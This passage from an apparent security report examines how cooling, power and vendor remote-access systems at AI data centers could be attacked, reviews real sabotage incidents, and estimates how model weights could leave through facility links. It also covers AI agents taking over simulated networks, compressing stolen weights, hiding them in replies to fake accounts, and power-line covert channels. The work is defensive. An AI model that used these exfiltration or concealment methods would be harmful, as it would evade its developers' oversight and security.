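Owners then have to install the fix on running equipment. Before staff restart a cooling controller, they need a backup controller, manual operation or a planned shutdown. Updating a UPS card should be easier, because the card is separate from the electronics that carry the power. Even so, a team updating 20 cards a night would need 50 nights to update 1,000.

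Updates can also cause failures. Schneider Electric advises customers to make backups and to try its patches on a test system or offline equipment first. This is sensible, since a faulty patch could stop the cooling just as an attack could, but it adds to the delay. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the published advisory which versions to look for. CISA's advisories therefore routinely recommend measures that work without a patch, such as keeping control systems off the internet, putting them behind firewalls and separating them from business networks.

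## How many of these systems can outsiders reach?

Almost all of these flaws require an attacker to first connect to the device or the network around it. In 2026, two security companies measured how often outsiders could do so. TrendAI searched the public internet for control systems near US data centers, and Claroty examined devices inside large data centers. Both companies sell products that find and protect such equipment, so they have a commercial reason to make the numbers sound alarming.

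### TrendAI's count from outside

TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* started with 1,063 separate data center sites, taken from a map that Business Insider had compiled using permits, utility filings and other public records. It then used Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and stores the replies. A building controller often replies with its maker, model and software version, and sometimes with the name of the room or chiller it serves.

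The researchers searched Shodan for devices that used industrial protocols within 1 kilometer of each site. They did not connect to any of the devices. The search returned 73,847 records, including duplicates, ordinary web servers and honeypots (decoys set up to study attackers). Filtering left 6,300 entries that TrendAI considers real control systems. Those entries share 3,991 internet addresses, so the number of separate devices may be lower.

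Most of these systems run buildings. BACnet accounts for 58% of the entries and the protocol of the Niagara integration platform for another 23%. Only 159 entries use Modbus, and four use DNP3, the protocol that utilities favor. TrendAI warns that its filters may have missed some DNP3 devices because other software often uses the same port. At 143 addresses, the scan got responses in more than one protocol, which usually indicates an integration platform.

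Many of the devices run old software. TrendAI compared their versions with lists of known flaws and matched 964 entries, or 15.3%, to a flaw with a severity score of 9 or more. It did not test whether any attack would work, and a version number does not show whether the owner has turned on the settings that some attacks require.

#### Where the devices really are

Shodan's locations come from internet providers' records. A provider usually registers a whole block of addresses to one place, such as its regional office or the city center, so every device in the block gets the same coordinates. In New York City, 423 addresses share a single point. TrendAI's 6,300 entries fall on 82 points, and 92% of the entries are at 15 of those points.

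The study therefore can't show that the devices belong to data centers. They could be in offices, schools or warehouses anywhere in a provider's service area. TrendAI acknowledges this but argues that it strengthens the main finding, since attackers could use any exposed device in an area with data centers. That argument is weak because an air conditioner across town normally has no connection to a data center's chillers.

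The method can also miss real exposure. If a gigawatt campus is in the countryside and its provider registers the address in a city 50 kilometers away, the search around the campus will not find it.

The best evidence that some of the devices belong to data centers is a group of 16 made by Vertiv, some under its Liebert brand. Vertiv specializes in UPS units and precision cooling for computer rooms. But hospitals and universities have computer rooms too, so these 16 may not all be at commercial data centers.

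#### Are newer data centers more exposed?

TrendAI also sorted the sites by the year of their first permit.

| First permit | Sites | Sites with an exposed device nearby | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 266 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 2010–2015 | 203 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2016–2020 | 267 | 27 | 10.1% |
| 2021 onward | 327 | 43 | 13.1% |

TrendAI suggests that companies hurrying to build AI data centers leave default settings and remote access in place, and that newer building equipment comes ready to connect to the internet. Both explanations are plausible, but these numbers provide little evidence for or against them.

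The gap between the oldest and newest sites is 8.2 percentage points. If the sites were independent, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But they are not independent, because most of the devices are at 15 locations, and a single location near a cluster of new data centers would make the whole cluster count as exposed. The rates probably depend at least as much on where companies built as on how they set up their equipment.

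#### Separate internet connections

TrendAI observed that most of the devices use ordinary business internet service from companies such as Verizon, AT&T and Cox, rather than the networks of large data centers. This observation does not depend on the devices' exact locations. TrendAI attributes it to facilities teams installing building systems and connecting them through whatever service is available in the mechanical room. The firewalls that protect the servers do not protect chillers connected this way.

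A chiller with its own internet connection puts the cooling at risk, but it could make the model weights either more or less secure. An intruder who comes in through that connection starts on a network that may have no link to the AI servers. But if the building management system (BMS) also exchanges data with the cluster manager, the connection gives the intruder a way around the main firewall.

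### Claroty's count from inside

Claroty's *State of CPS Security* avoids the location problem because all the devices it covers are inside data centers. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, a broad term that includes OT.) The company analyzed 750,805 devices at what it calls the world's biggest data centers and published the results on July 29, 2026, according to its announcement (Claroty (2026)). Claroty does not say how many sites it covered or how it chose them. The sites probably belong to customers of its monitoring products, whose security could be better or worse than average.

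Of these devices, 174,577 are what Claroty calls data center infrastructure, which includes power distribution, UPS units, cooling and fire protection. Claroty counted how many were directly exposed to the internet and how many were "one hop" from a system that makes risky outbound connections:

directly exposed: 993 ÷ 174,577 = 0.57%

one hop away: 32,157 ÷ 174,577 = 18.4%

Claroty reports that 0.4% of these devices are directly exposed to the internet, but its own counts give about one in 176, or 0.6%. Direct exposure is rare by either figure. It is more common among ordinary computers in the same data centers, at 3%, although some of the exposed computers are probably web servers that are supposed to be on the internet.

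The next table gives the results by type of equipment, with the exposure percentages recalculated from Claroty's counts. For the BMS, Claroty bases its exposure analysis on 39,335 devices and its protocol and firmware analysis on 66,395. It doesn't explain the difference, so the columns may not describe the same devices.

| Equipment | Directly exposed | One hop away | Insecure protocols | Outdated firmware |
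|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMS | 0.7% | 14% | 88% | 40% |
| Power monitoring | 0% | 19% | 82% | 59% |
| Power distribution units | 0.2% | 41% | Not given | Not given |
| Cooling | 0.03% | 33% | Not given | Not given |
| UPS | 0.5% | Not given | 86% | 23% |
| PLCs and SCADA | 0.8% | Not given | 85% | 48% |

The high figures for insecure protocols are unsurprising because BACnet and Modbus are the standard protocols for this equipment. Flaws that attackers are known to use are much less common. Claroty found them in 0.6% of the UPS units and 1.2% of the BMS devices, but in 14% of the PLCs and SCADA systems. An intruder who reaches a typical device in these data centers may not need a flaw, because the device will accept an ordinary command.

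#### Why one hop is not a path to the weights

Suppose a power meter sends its readings to a monitoring server, which contacts a cloud service for updates. The meter has no internet connection of its own, but Claroty would probably count it as one hop away if it judged the server's connection risky. Its definition is loose enough to include devices that communicate with shared network equipment that "happens to have an internet-facing component."

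To use this hop, an intruder would first have to take over the server. An outbound connection doesn't automatically let anyone in, so the intruder might have to compromise the cloud service or tamper with an update. The server would also have to be able to send commands to the meter, not just receive its readings.

A thief who reached a facility device would still have to get from the facility network to the network that holds the model weights, and Claroty did not count how many facility devices could communicate with AI servers. A power distribution unit three hops from the internet but on the same management network as the servers would be worse than one that is a single hop from the internet but has no path to the weights.

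The 18.4% figure can also exaggerate the number of separate problems. If 5,000 meters report to one server, that server puts all 5,000 one hop away, and securing it would protect them all. The figure is more useful as a warning about disruption, since an intruder who controls such a server may be able to switch off many devices at once.

### Remote access for makers and contractors

Some outsiders have permission to connect. Makers of turbines, fuel cells, batteries, chillers and UPS units often monitor their products remotely to spot failing parts early and fix some problems without a visit. Trane does this with its cooling controllers, for example, and APC with its Smart-UPS units.

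A typical link works as follows.

1. A gateway, a small computer at the site, collects measurements from the equipment's controllers. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and generators, uses the sensors that are already there.
2. The gateway sends the measurements to the maker's server. It usually opens the connection itself.
3. Software on the server looks for early signs of trouble and alerts an engineer.
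4. The engineer calls the site's staff or, if the link allows it, logs in and changes a setting.

Many links need only the first three steps, and their data could flow one way. The fourth step is the most useful to an intruder, and makers handle it differently. GE Vernova sells three versions of a remote link called Visor. Hardware and software limits keep one version read-only. A second lets engineers change software and control equipment "as if they were on site," after several levels of approval. The third can switch between these two modes. A campus that buys the second or third version should make sure one of those approvals comes from its own staff.

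VBR Turbine Partners, a company that services gas turbines, adds a physical switch in the customer's control room. The customer turns it on for a repair and off afterward, and the connection also goes through a temporary VPN. An intruder on the internet cannot flip the switch, so only someone at the site can open the link. The switch does not help if the contractor's laptop is compromised during the repair, or if someone forgets to turn it off.

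TrendAI reports that vendors often want remote access and that the simplest way to provide it is a fixed internet address with port forwarding, a router rule that passes incoming traffic straight to a device. This is also the least secure arrangement, because anyone who finds the address can try to connect. Some of TrendAI's 6,300 entries are probably authorized links of this kind.

#### Fuel cells and turbines

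Remote access will matter more as campuses generate more of their own power. Bloom Energy sells fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it, and data centers are among its customers. According to its brochure (Bloom Energy (2025)), a standard unit produces 325 kilowatts and the company monitors and maintains every one. A campus would need about 770 of these units to generate 250 megawatts, and all of them would be linked to one company.

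The brochure's diagram labels the network connection "Remote Monitoring & Control." In a Connecticut filing, Bloom Energy (2016) explained that an operator at its remote center could start any of a unit's emergency sequences. It also explained that a unit stops its fuel supply and shuts down when its safety circuits detect a problem, which is sensible for equipment that runs on gas at more than 800 °C. If remote operators can still start these sequences, an intruder at the center could probably use them to cut power to a data center, or to several customers at once.

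These links can also last a long time. Bloom Energy's *Q4 2025 Financial Results* reports service contract terms of five to 20 years, although customers can cancel each year.

Monitoring centers for turbines are larger still. Power Magazine's *How GE Vernova’s Monitoring & Diagnostics Center Scaled APM*, an announcement for a GE Vernova-sponsored webinar, refers to more than 1,000 power plants. According to GE, its center also monitored battery storage in 2018. Customers get constant monitoring by specialists few could afford to hire, but a break-in at one center could affect many sites.

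#### Who can use the links?

The people with access include the maker's engineers and sometimes outside contractors, whose stolen credentials attackers have used before. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists more than 150 people in Bloom Energy's field service and remote monitoring teams. GE Vernova offers customers access to engineers worldwide at any hour and remote tuning of a gas turbine's combustion. A campus with ten such suppliers could easily have several hundred outsiders whose accounts, if stolen, would let an intruder in.

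A link gives access to the AI servers if it runs through a remote-access host that server administrators also use, but not if it ends at a turbine's controller.

Neither company's measurement shows how common these links are. Shodan normally cannot detect a gateway that only opens outbound connections. Claroty's one-hop figure may include some of these gateways, but it does not separate a maker's link from other outbound connections. Apparently, no public estimate exists of how many AI data centers have equipment that its maker can control remotely.

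### Undocumented communication parts

Owners can restrict a remote link only if they know it exists. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found that some Chinese solar inverters contained communication devices not listed in the product documents. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current. The report relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said inspectors had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

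A hidden cellular radio would be serious because it can connect to the outside without passing through the site's firewall. Facilities Dive pointed out that this could matter to any facility with its own solar panels or batteries, and large AI campuses increasingly have batteries. But the sources did not disclose how many devices the experts had examined, and an undocumented part is not necessarily malicious. A manufacturer may buy a standard circuit board that includes a radio and never turn the radio on.

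The US Department of Energy later looked into the reports, and its analysis, dated January 20, 2026, went to energy companies but not to the public. The Reuters reporter Nichola Groom, who saw a copy, wrote that the department had inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions. Two of the inverters did not match their documents, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless.

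pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar* (2026) adds a likely reason for such differences. Product documents often list only the communication features that are turned on. The department also noted that manufacturers could keep remote access for warranty or safety work, though contracts often mention this. It advised owners to check which communication features their equipment has and turn off the ones they do not need.

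This analysis is the best public evidence, and it makes the original report look less alarming, but it isn't conclusive. Even if the 30 inverters had been a random sample, finding no malicious ones would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. The analysis also covered only inverters, so the claim about radios in batteries remains unconfirmed. In a separate Danish case, the suspicious parts were in energy equipment other than solar, according to a Danish trade group cited by pv magazine.

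#### The US response

The US government has restricted new equipment anyway. On July 28, 2026, the communications regulator added foreign-made inverters to a list of products that cannot get the approval generally needed for sale in the United States. The regulator cited the danger that foreign companies could turn inverters off remotely or use them to collect data (FCC 2026). Companies could do either through a documented remote link, so this argument does not depend on hidden parts.

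On August 20, the regulator narrowed the restriction to inverters that can both feed power into the grid and accept a remote connection, wired or wireless. The revised notice (FCC, 2026) quotes the Department of War's reasoning that other inverters pose only local risks, which owners can generally manage themselves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concludes that the restriction is now less likely to cover UPS units and similar equipment inside data centers. Equipment already approved can stay in use.

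The narrower rule makes sense for protecting the grid, but it leaves much of the risk to an AI campus in place. A UPS that cannot send power to the grid can still cut off the servers it supplies, and at a gigawatt campus a "local" failure could be very expensive. The rule also does not address remote access to American-made equipment, which an intruder could misuse just as easily.

A presidential order of August 26 covers equipment on the high-voltage grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) cites the growth of data centers and AI as one reason the threat has become more acute. The order applies to transmission at 69 kilovolts and above, according to SecurityWeek's *Trump Order Aims to Block Foreign Backdoors in US Power Grid Gear*, so it may affect the substations that supply large campuses. The American Public Power Association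 reports that the energy secretary has 120 days, until December 24, to name the equipment and manufacturers. Unlike the inverter rule, the order also addresses equipment already installed, which the secretary may recommend isolating, monitoring or replacing, according to the law firm Steptoe.

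## What have real attacks on such systems done?

Attackers have repeatedly sabotaged cooling and power equipment, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used it to steal data. The two cases people most often cite as proof, at Target and at Google's Sydney office, do not show this.

### Refrigeration controllers in Europe

The largest recent attack hit refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French supermarkets overnight on October 11–12, 2026. The French government's account, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), reports that the attackers changed the settings for defrosting, which normally warms a unit briefly to melt ice. They set the target temperature to 50 °C, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). Stores threw out large amounts of food, and at least 15 fires started.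 Estimates of the cost range from several million euros to the tens of millions that one supermarket owner suggested to Reuters.

The method was probably simple. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) concludes that the controllers were on the public internet with default passwords and settings. An attacker who logged in could use technicians' ordinary commands without installing malware. The attackers probably did not spread from store to store, since each exposed controller was a separate way in.

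Much of the equipment came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which in 2025 had disclosed a way to bypass the login on some of its controllers. Soon after the attack, Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, reported that nobody knew whether the attackers had used the published flaws. Canelakes (2026), in *'Of extreme gravity'*, reported that Danfoss described most of the affected equipment as old products that no longer receive updates. The evidence that default passwords were involved is strongest for Dutch stores hit in November, because Danfoss itself confirmed it there.

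#### The second wave and the blood service

On the night of November 1–2, attackers shut down or reprogrammed refrigeration at at least 115 supermarkets in seven other European countries. They also reached cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service, this time through a contractor's remote-monitoring software.

*Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026) identifies the contractor as Coolworld. The attackers raised the setting to 110 °C on units normally kept at about −30 °C. A technician noticed the rising temperatures during the night, and the blood service lost no products. DomainTools Investigations credits independent monitoring for this outcome.

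This is the refrigeration case most like an attack on a data center, because large campuses also let outside companies monitor their cooling. Claroty's *The Physical Cost of Digital Attacks on Healthcare OT* (2026) reports that 52% of surveyed healthcare leaders had partial or no monitoring of outside connections to their operational networks.

A data center would have much less time to react than a blood bank, because the water in a dense rack overheats within seconds once it stops flowing. A technician could not arrive in time to keep the computers running. Fires are less likely, since chillers that keep water above freezing generally do not need defrost heaters.

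Independent sensors would still help. According to Martin, Claroty's researchers had shown before the attacks that a compromised Danfoss controller could turn off cooling while displaying normal temperatures.

#### Who did it?

On November 9, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for the October attack. Reuters' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) lists the evidence as digital infrastructure, similarities to other intrusions and traces of Farsi. Prosecutors also cited internet addresses linked to devices in Iran.

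Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, had already claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks in a video. DomainTools Investigations notes that the technical details in the video were already public, and that no independent evidence supports either the groups' claim or France's accusation. Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state, because the attacks were so unsophisticated. But that doesn't rule out a state, since even a state has no reason to use a more sophisticated method when default passwords work.

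France's accusation is probably right for October, because its cybersecurity agency, military and intelligence services reached the conclusion together, and CERT-FR reports that the unit had claimed earlier attacks on industrial controllers, including refrigeration equipment in Israel. It is less certain who carried out the November attacks because, according to ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques contre des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026), France's accusation does not cover those in other countries.

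The unit's targets may also include power equipment. CERT-FR links the October attack to simultaneous attacks on Schneider Electric devices at small French hydroelectric plants, which had moderate effects. Cooling Post's *Keeping systems safe from cyber attacks* reports that an Iranian-sponsored attack in Israel reprogrammed a food processing company's refrigeration controllers and destroyed the compressors. Data center chillers also have compressors, and replacing a large compressor can take much longer than restoring a setting.

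### The US warning

On November 5, CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies warned about attacks on refrigeration controllers worldwide. They said attackers can get in by bypassing the login, injecting code or exploiting weak settings, and that operators could become unable to see current temperatures. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) notes that the agencies named no manufacturer, specific flaw or attacker.

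Federal officials' advice on attacks against refrigeration systems included taking controllers off the public internet, isolating them from other networks and reviewing the permitted range of set points (gHale, 2026, *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*). Data centers were not among the sectors they named, but all three measures would suit a chiller plant.

Attacks may also have occurred in the United States, where refrigeration failed at six or more military commissaries (grocery stores on bases). Investigators began looking into the failures in late August. *US agencies warn of refrigeration hacks amid suspected attacks on military bases* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials suspect hackers linked to Iran, but nobody has publicly confirmed an attack.

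According to an earlier warning, *CISA, Partners Release Fact Sheet on Securing Automatic Tank Gauge Systems*, attackers had broken into fuel tank gauges exposed to the internet and altered them. The government had not identified the attackers. If a data center used similar gauges on its diesel tanks, a false reading could hide a shortage until the generators had to run.

### Grid connections in Poland

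On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, published its findings in *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The attackers came in through firewalls that also provided remote access and did not require a second login factor, then reached the substations that connect the farms to the grid.

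Several kinds of device at the farms still had default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto remote terminal units and deleted files from protective relays and other equipment. The grid operator lost live data from the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity.

The same attackers also tried to erase computers at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. They had been in its network for months and had stolen information about its operations. Security software blocked the attempt, and the plant kept supplying heat.

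The damage is well documented, but investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska connected the attackers' infrastructure to a group that US officials associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET linked the data-wiping software to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, with medium confidence.

This case is the most relevant to a campus's grid link because the attackers damaged the same kinds of terminal units and relays that a campus has at its substation. A similar attack could cut a campus's data link while leaving its power on. If the campus's agreement with the utility made live data a condition of full power, the campus might still have to reduce its load.

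### Killnet's claim about UPS units

In April 2026, Killnet, a pro-Russian hacking group, claimed to control UPS units made by Alpha Technologies. The claim is weak evidence because such groups gain publicity from exaggeration. Even a screenshot of a control page could show just one unit or a demonstration system, and would not prove that the group could turn anything off.

Alpha is best known for backup power in telephone and cable networks, so the claim, even if true, might not involve data centers. It should not count as an attack on a UPS unless Alpha or an independent investigator confirms it.

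### Target and Google's Sydney office

In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Target Hackers Broke in Via HVAC Company* (2014) that the thieves had used a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air conditioning contractor. Many people have since described the theft as a break-in through the cooling system.

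As far as the public record shows, the attack did not involve cooling controls. Fazio said that it used its connection to Target only for billing, contracts and project management, and that it did not monitor or control Target's cooling remotely. The thieves went from Fazio's business account to Target's business network and then to its cash registers. They might have been able to do the same with a login stolen from an accounting firm.

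The Target breach still shows why contractors' accounts matter. A US Senate committee's staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), concluded that Target appeared not to have properly isolated its most sensitive systems.

Also in 2013, the security researchers Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle reached a real building management system (BMS) at Google's Sydney office. The system was connected to the internet and ran an unpatched version of Tridium's Niagara software. Kim Zetter, in *Researchers Hack Building Control System at Google Australia Office* (2013), reported that they obtained an administrator's password and opened a control panel showing floor plans and water pipes.

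Google said the panel controlled only heating and air conditioning, and an internal report found it could not operate the electricity, elevators or doors. The researchers reported the problem to Google, which took the system off the internet. The researchers did not show a route to Google's office computers or data. An intruder might have found one with more time, but the case proves only that a very capable technology company left a BMS exposed.

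### Do facility systems lead to data?

The claim that control systems give intruders a path into other networks needs cases where an intruder started in the equipment and then reached ordinary computers. The cases above include none, so cases from outside data centers are useful here.

Attacks in the opposite direction, from IT to equipment, are well documented. In December 2015, attackers sent malicious emails to staff at Ukrainian power companies, stole logins from the business networks and used them to reach the grid controls. They opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They also scheduled UPS units to shut down, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the US electricity industry's information-sharing center and the training organization SANS.

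Cooling Post reports a more ordinary example at a health facility in Winnipeg, Canada, where ransomware disrupted several building systems.

The best-known case of attackers moving from equipment into IT systems comes from Darktrace, a security company. It reported in 2017 that attackers had entered a casino's network through a fish tank's internet-connected sensors and sent 10 gigabytes of data to Finland. The story is plausible but hard to check because Darktrace did not name the casino. Darktrace also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells products that detect such attacks.

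Attacks on office devices provide better evidence. Microsoft's *Corporate IoT – a path to intrusion* (2019) describes how Russian military hackers entered customers' networks through a phone, a printer and a video decoder, then searched for other computers and more powerful accounts. Some of the devices still had the manufacturer's default password. Unlike many chiller controllers, however, these devices were already on office networks.

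| Case | Way in | How far the intruders got | Effect | Evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Exposed controllers, probably with default passwords | Controllers at about 700 sites | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires | Strong for the effects, weaker for who did it | Disruption |
| French blood service, 2026 | Contractor's monitoring software | Cold rooms at three sites | Changed temperatures, no losses | Strong | Disruption |
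| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote-access firewalls | Terminal units and relays | Lost data and remote control | Strong | Disruption |
| Alpha UPS units, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | The attackers' claim | Unproven disruption |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Malicious emails | Breakers and UPS units | Blackout for 225,000 customers | Strong | IT to equipment |
| Target, 2013 | Contractor's stolen login | Cash registers | 40 million card numbers stolen | Strong | IT to IT |
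| Google Sydney, 2013 | Exposed BMS | Heating and air conditioning panel | None, a researchers' test | Strong | Equipment only |
| Casino fish tank, 2017 | Tank sensors | Casino network | 10 gigabytes sent out | One company's account | Equipment to IT |
| Microsoft's customers, 2019 | Phone, printer, video decoder | Office networks | Search for more access | Fairly strong | Office devices to IT |

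Real attacks have shown that facility systems can be used for sabotage. Data theft through them is possible but poorly documented, likely in part because thieves have easier routes, such as a stolen employee login. Another likely reason is that many attackers of industrial equipment want to cause visible damage and can stop once they control the equipment.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that these systems are safe, because facility controllers often keep few records and an owner might never learn that a thief had passed through one. In an incident that the security company S-RM reported in 2025, a ransomware gang was already in a company's network when security software blocked its attempt to encrypt the files. The gang then took over a webcam that had no such software and encrypted the files from there. An intruder could use a BMS server in the same way if it shared a network with more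 valuable computers.

### What can AI models do on simulated networks?

Moving from a controller to a well-protected server takes many steps, and until recently it also took a skilled person's time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far models can get without human help.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested AI agents on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over and a simulated industrial network that took seven. On the company network, a 2024 model completed 1.7 steps on average, while a model released in February 2026 completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. The best single attempt reached step 22. On the industrial network, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

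In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did not complete the industrial network test, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack controllers, and it is also eight months old.

The institute's newest results are much stronger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models took over a hardened company network in every run they completed, although the institute had not planted a weakness for them to find. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or less.

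The conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. A real campus would have staff watching for intruders, and its internal networks would be different.

Even so, the low cost makes the historical record less reassuring. Human attackers may have ignored many routes from equipment to data because exploring them took weeks of expert work and might fail. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, an attacker could afford to try every facility device within reach.

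## Could model weights leave through a facility or grid link?

To steal a model's weights, an attacker needs initial access to the network, a route to a computer that can read the weights, a path out of the network, enough bandwidth to send a very large file, and enough time to finish before anyone notices. A facility or grid link can provide some of these, but rarely all.

| Requirement | Does a facility or grid link supply it? |
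|---|---|
| Foothold | Often, because the equipment has many flaws and outsiders have remote access |
| Route to the weights | Not by itself; the thief also needs a shared system, such as a backup server |
| Way out | Often, because readings leave for the utility or the equipment's maker |
| Capacity | Depends on the link, from a few kilobits to a gigabit or more per second |
| Time unnoticed | Often, because many controllers keep few records |

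Finding a route is usually the hardest part. A shared remote-access host or backup server can provide one. Both fit attack routes that Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* takes from RAND, including less secure ways to log in and less secure copies of sensitive data.

### How long would the transfer take?

Suppose a thief has a foothold, a route and a way out. The time needed to send a file is:

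time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ usable bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. The usable rate is lower than the link's rated speed, because the link also carries its normal traffic, addresses and error checks. For a terabyte (TB) of weights at 1 megabit per second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

| File | 9.6 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
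| 1 TB of weights | 26 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| The same weights, compressed 16 times | 20 months | 5.8 days | 8 minutes |
| The same weights, compressed 100 times | 96 days | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
| 10 MB of keys or research code | 2.3 hours | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

The slowest speed is typical of old serial lines to industrial equipment. Such a line protects uncompressed weights very well, since the model would be obsolete long before the transfer finished. It gives little protection to small secrets, because ten megabytes can hold a large collection of passwords and encryption keys, or the code behind a new training method.

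A small secret can also be worth as much as the weights. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of a model, perhaps from a stolen backup, needs only the key. A 256-bit key takes 27 milliseconds to send at 9.6 kbit/s.

### Compression and detection

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers compress a model only as far as it can still run efficiently. A thief can compress it further, because the stolen copy does not have to work right away and more training can repair it later.

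The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6% lower than the original's. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold compared with the usual 16 bits per parameter.

The 100-fold figure is less certain. It appears to rest mainly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, which does not show how well a repaired copy would work. Developers also often run models in formats two to four times smaller than the original, and a thief who copied one of those would gain less by compressing it further.

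Compression matters partly because a shorter transfer is less likely to attract attention. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance, p, of noticing the theft each day. The chance of finishing a transfer that takes T days is then:

(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds 39% of the time. Compressing the file 16-fold raises this to 94%. On the 9.6 kbit/s line, 16-fold compression gives the thief only a 0.2% chance, but 100-fold compression would give 38%. If compression that strong works on the largest models, even a very slow line would not be enough protection alone.

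### Capacity and normal traffic

Many links can carry far more data than they normally do. Suppose a campus sends its utility 5,000 readings every four seconds, at 16 bytes each:

5,000 × 16 bytes × 8 ÷ 4 seconds = 160,000 bits per second

These readings use 0.016% of a gigabit fiber link's capacity. An intruder could use the rest to send a terabyte in a little over two hours. Traffic would rise to about 6,000 times its normal level, which is easy to detect if someone is measuring it, but they would have to react within two hours to stop the transfer before it finished.

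A more patient thief could add 10% to the normal traffic, or 16 kbit/s. At that rate, the terabyte would take about 16 years to send, but 10 MB of keys or code would take only 83 minutes. Monitoring traffic volume can therefore protect the weights on a fast link, but it does much less to protect small secrets. Without monitoring or an enforced limit, a fast link that carries slow telemetry leaves both the weights and small secrets exposed.

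The old serial line's one real advantage is that nobody can speed it up remotely. A speed limit set in software is equally effective only while the intruder cannot change it.

Links that carry files are harder to monitor because large bursts are normal on them. If a typical fault recording is 4 MB, a thief could disguise 10 MB of secrets as three recordings, but would need 250,000 recordings to move a terabyte.

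Operators can also limit the total amount of data that leaves the site. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so a developer can compress its model's legitimate replies and set a stricter limit. But a one-terabyte model compressed 100 times is only 10 GB, so the limit may have to be lower than it first seems. It also has to cover every exit, including any maintenance link that only the facilities team knows about.

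### What if the facility network is only the way in?

These calculations assume that the weights leave over the facility link. An intruder could instead enter through a chiller controller, reach a server that holds the weights, and send them out over the server's own internet connection. The facility link would only have to carry commands, and a 1,000-byte command takes less than a second at 9.6 kbit/s.

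Brown and colleagues model the second half of such a theft, getting the weights out. Their intruder already controls a server that answers users' requests, and hides pieces of the weights in its replies to fake accounts. Text replies can carry little hidden data. If each account receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes, and a tenth of that is hidden data, 10,000 accounts would need about 11 months to collect 10 GB. Hiding the data in images, audio or video would be much faster.

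An intruder who controls the door system could let in an accomplice, who could carry a terabyte of weights out on a pocket-sized drive instead of sending them over a network.

The objection is correct, so a slow facility link cannot be the main protection for the weights. It still closes one route out, which is useful if the others are well guarded. Nevo recommends limiting how fast people and programs can read the weights, which helps whichever route a thief uses.

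An attacker could also use the facility link only to send data out. For example, malware might reach the AI servers through a software update and then send stolen keys out among the pump readings.

### Covert signals through wiring and air

A thief with no network path might still be able to send data through the building's wiring. Security researchers call this a covert channel. A program deliberately changes something physical, such as the power its computer draws, and a receiver elsewhere reads the changes as ones and zeros.

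In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) sent data from computers by varying the processor's workload and measuring the resulting changes in current. With a sensor on the computer's own power cable, a desktop PC sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. The highest error-free rate for a server was 100 bits per second, and at 500 bits per second about a quarter of the bits were wrong. At the building's main electrical panel, where other equipment adds noise, the PC reached 10 bits per second with 4.2% errors. The method requires malware on the computer and someone to attach a sensor to the wiring.

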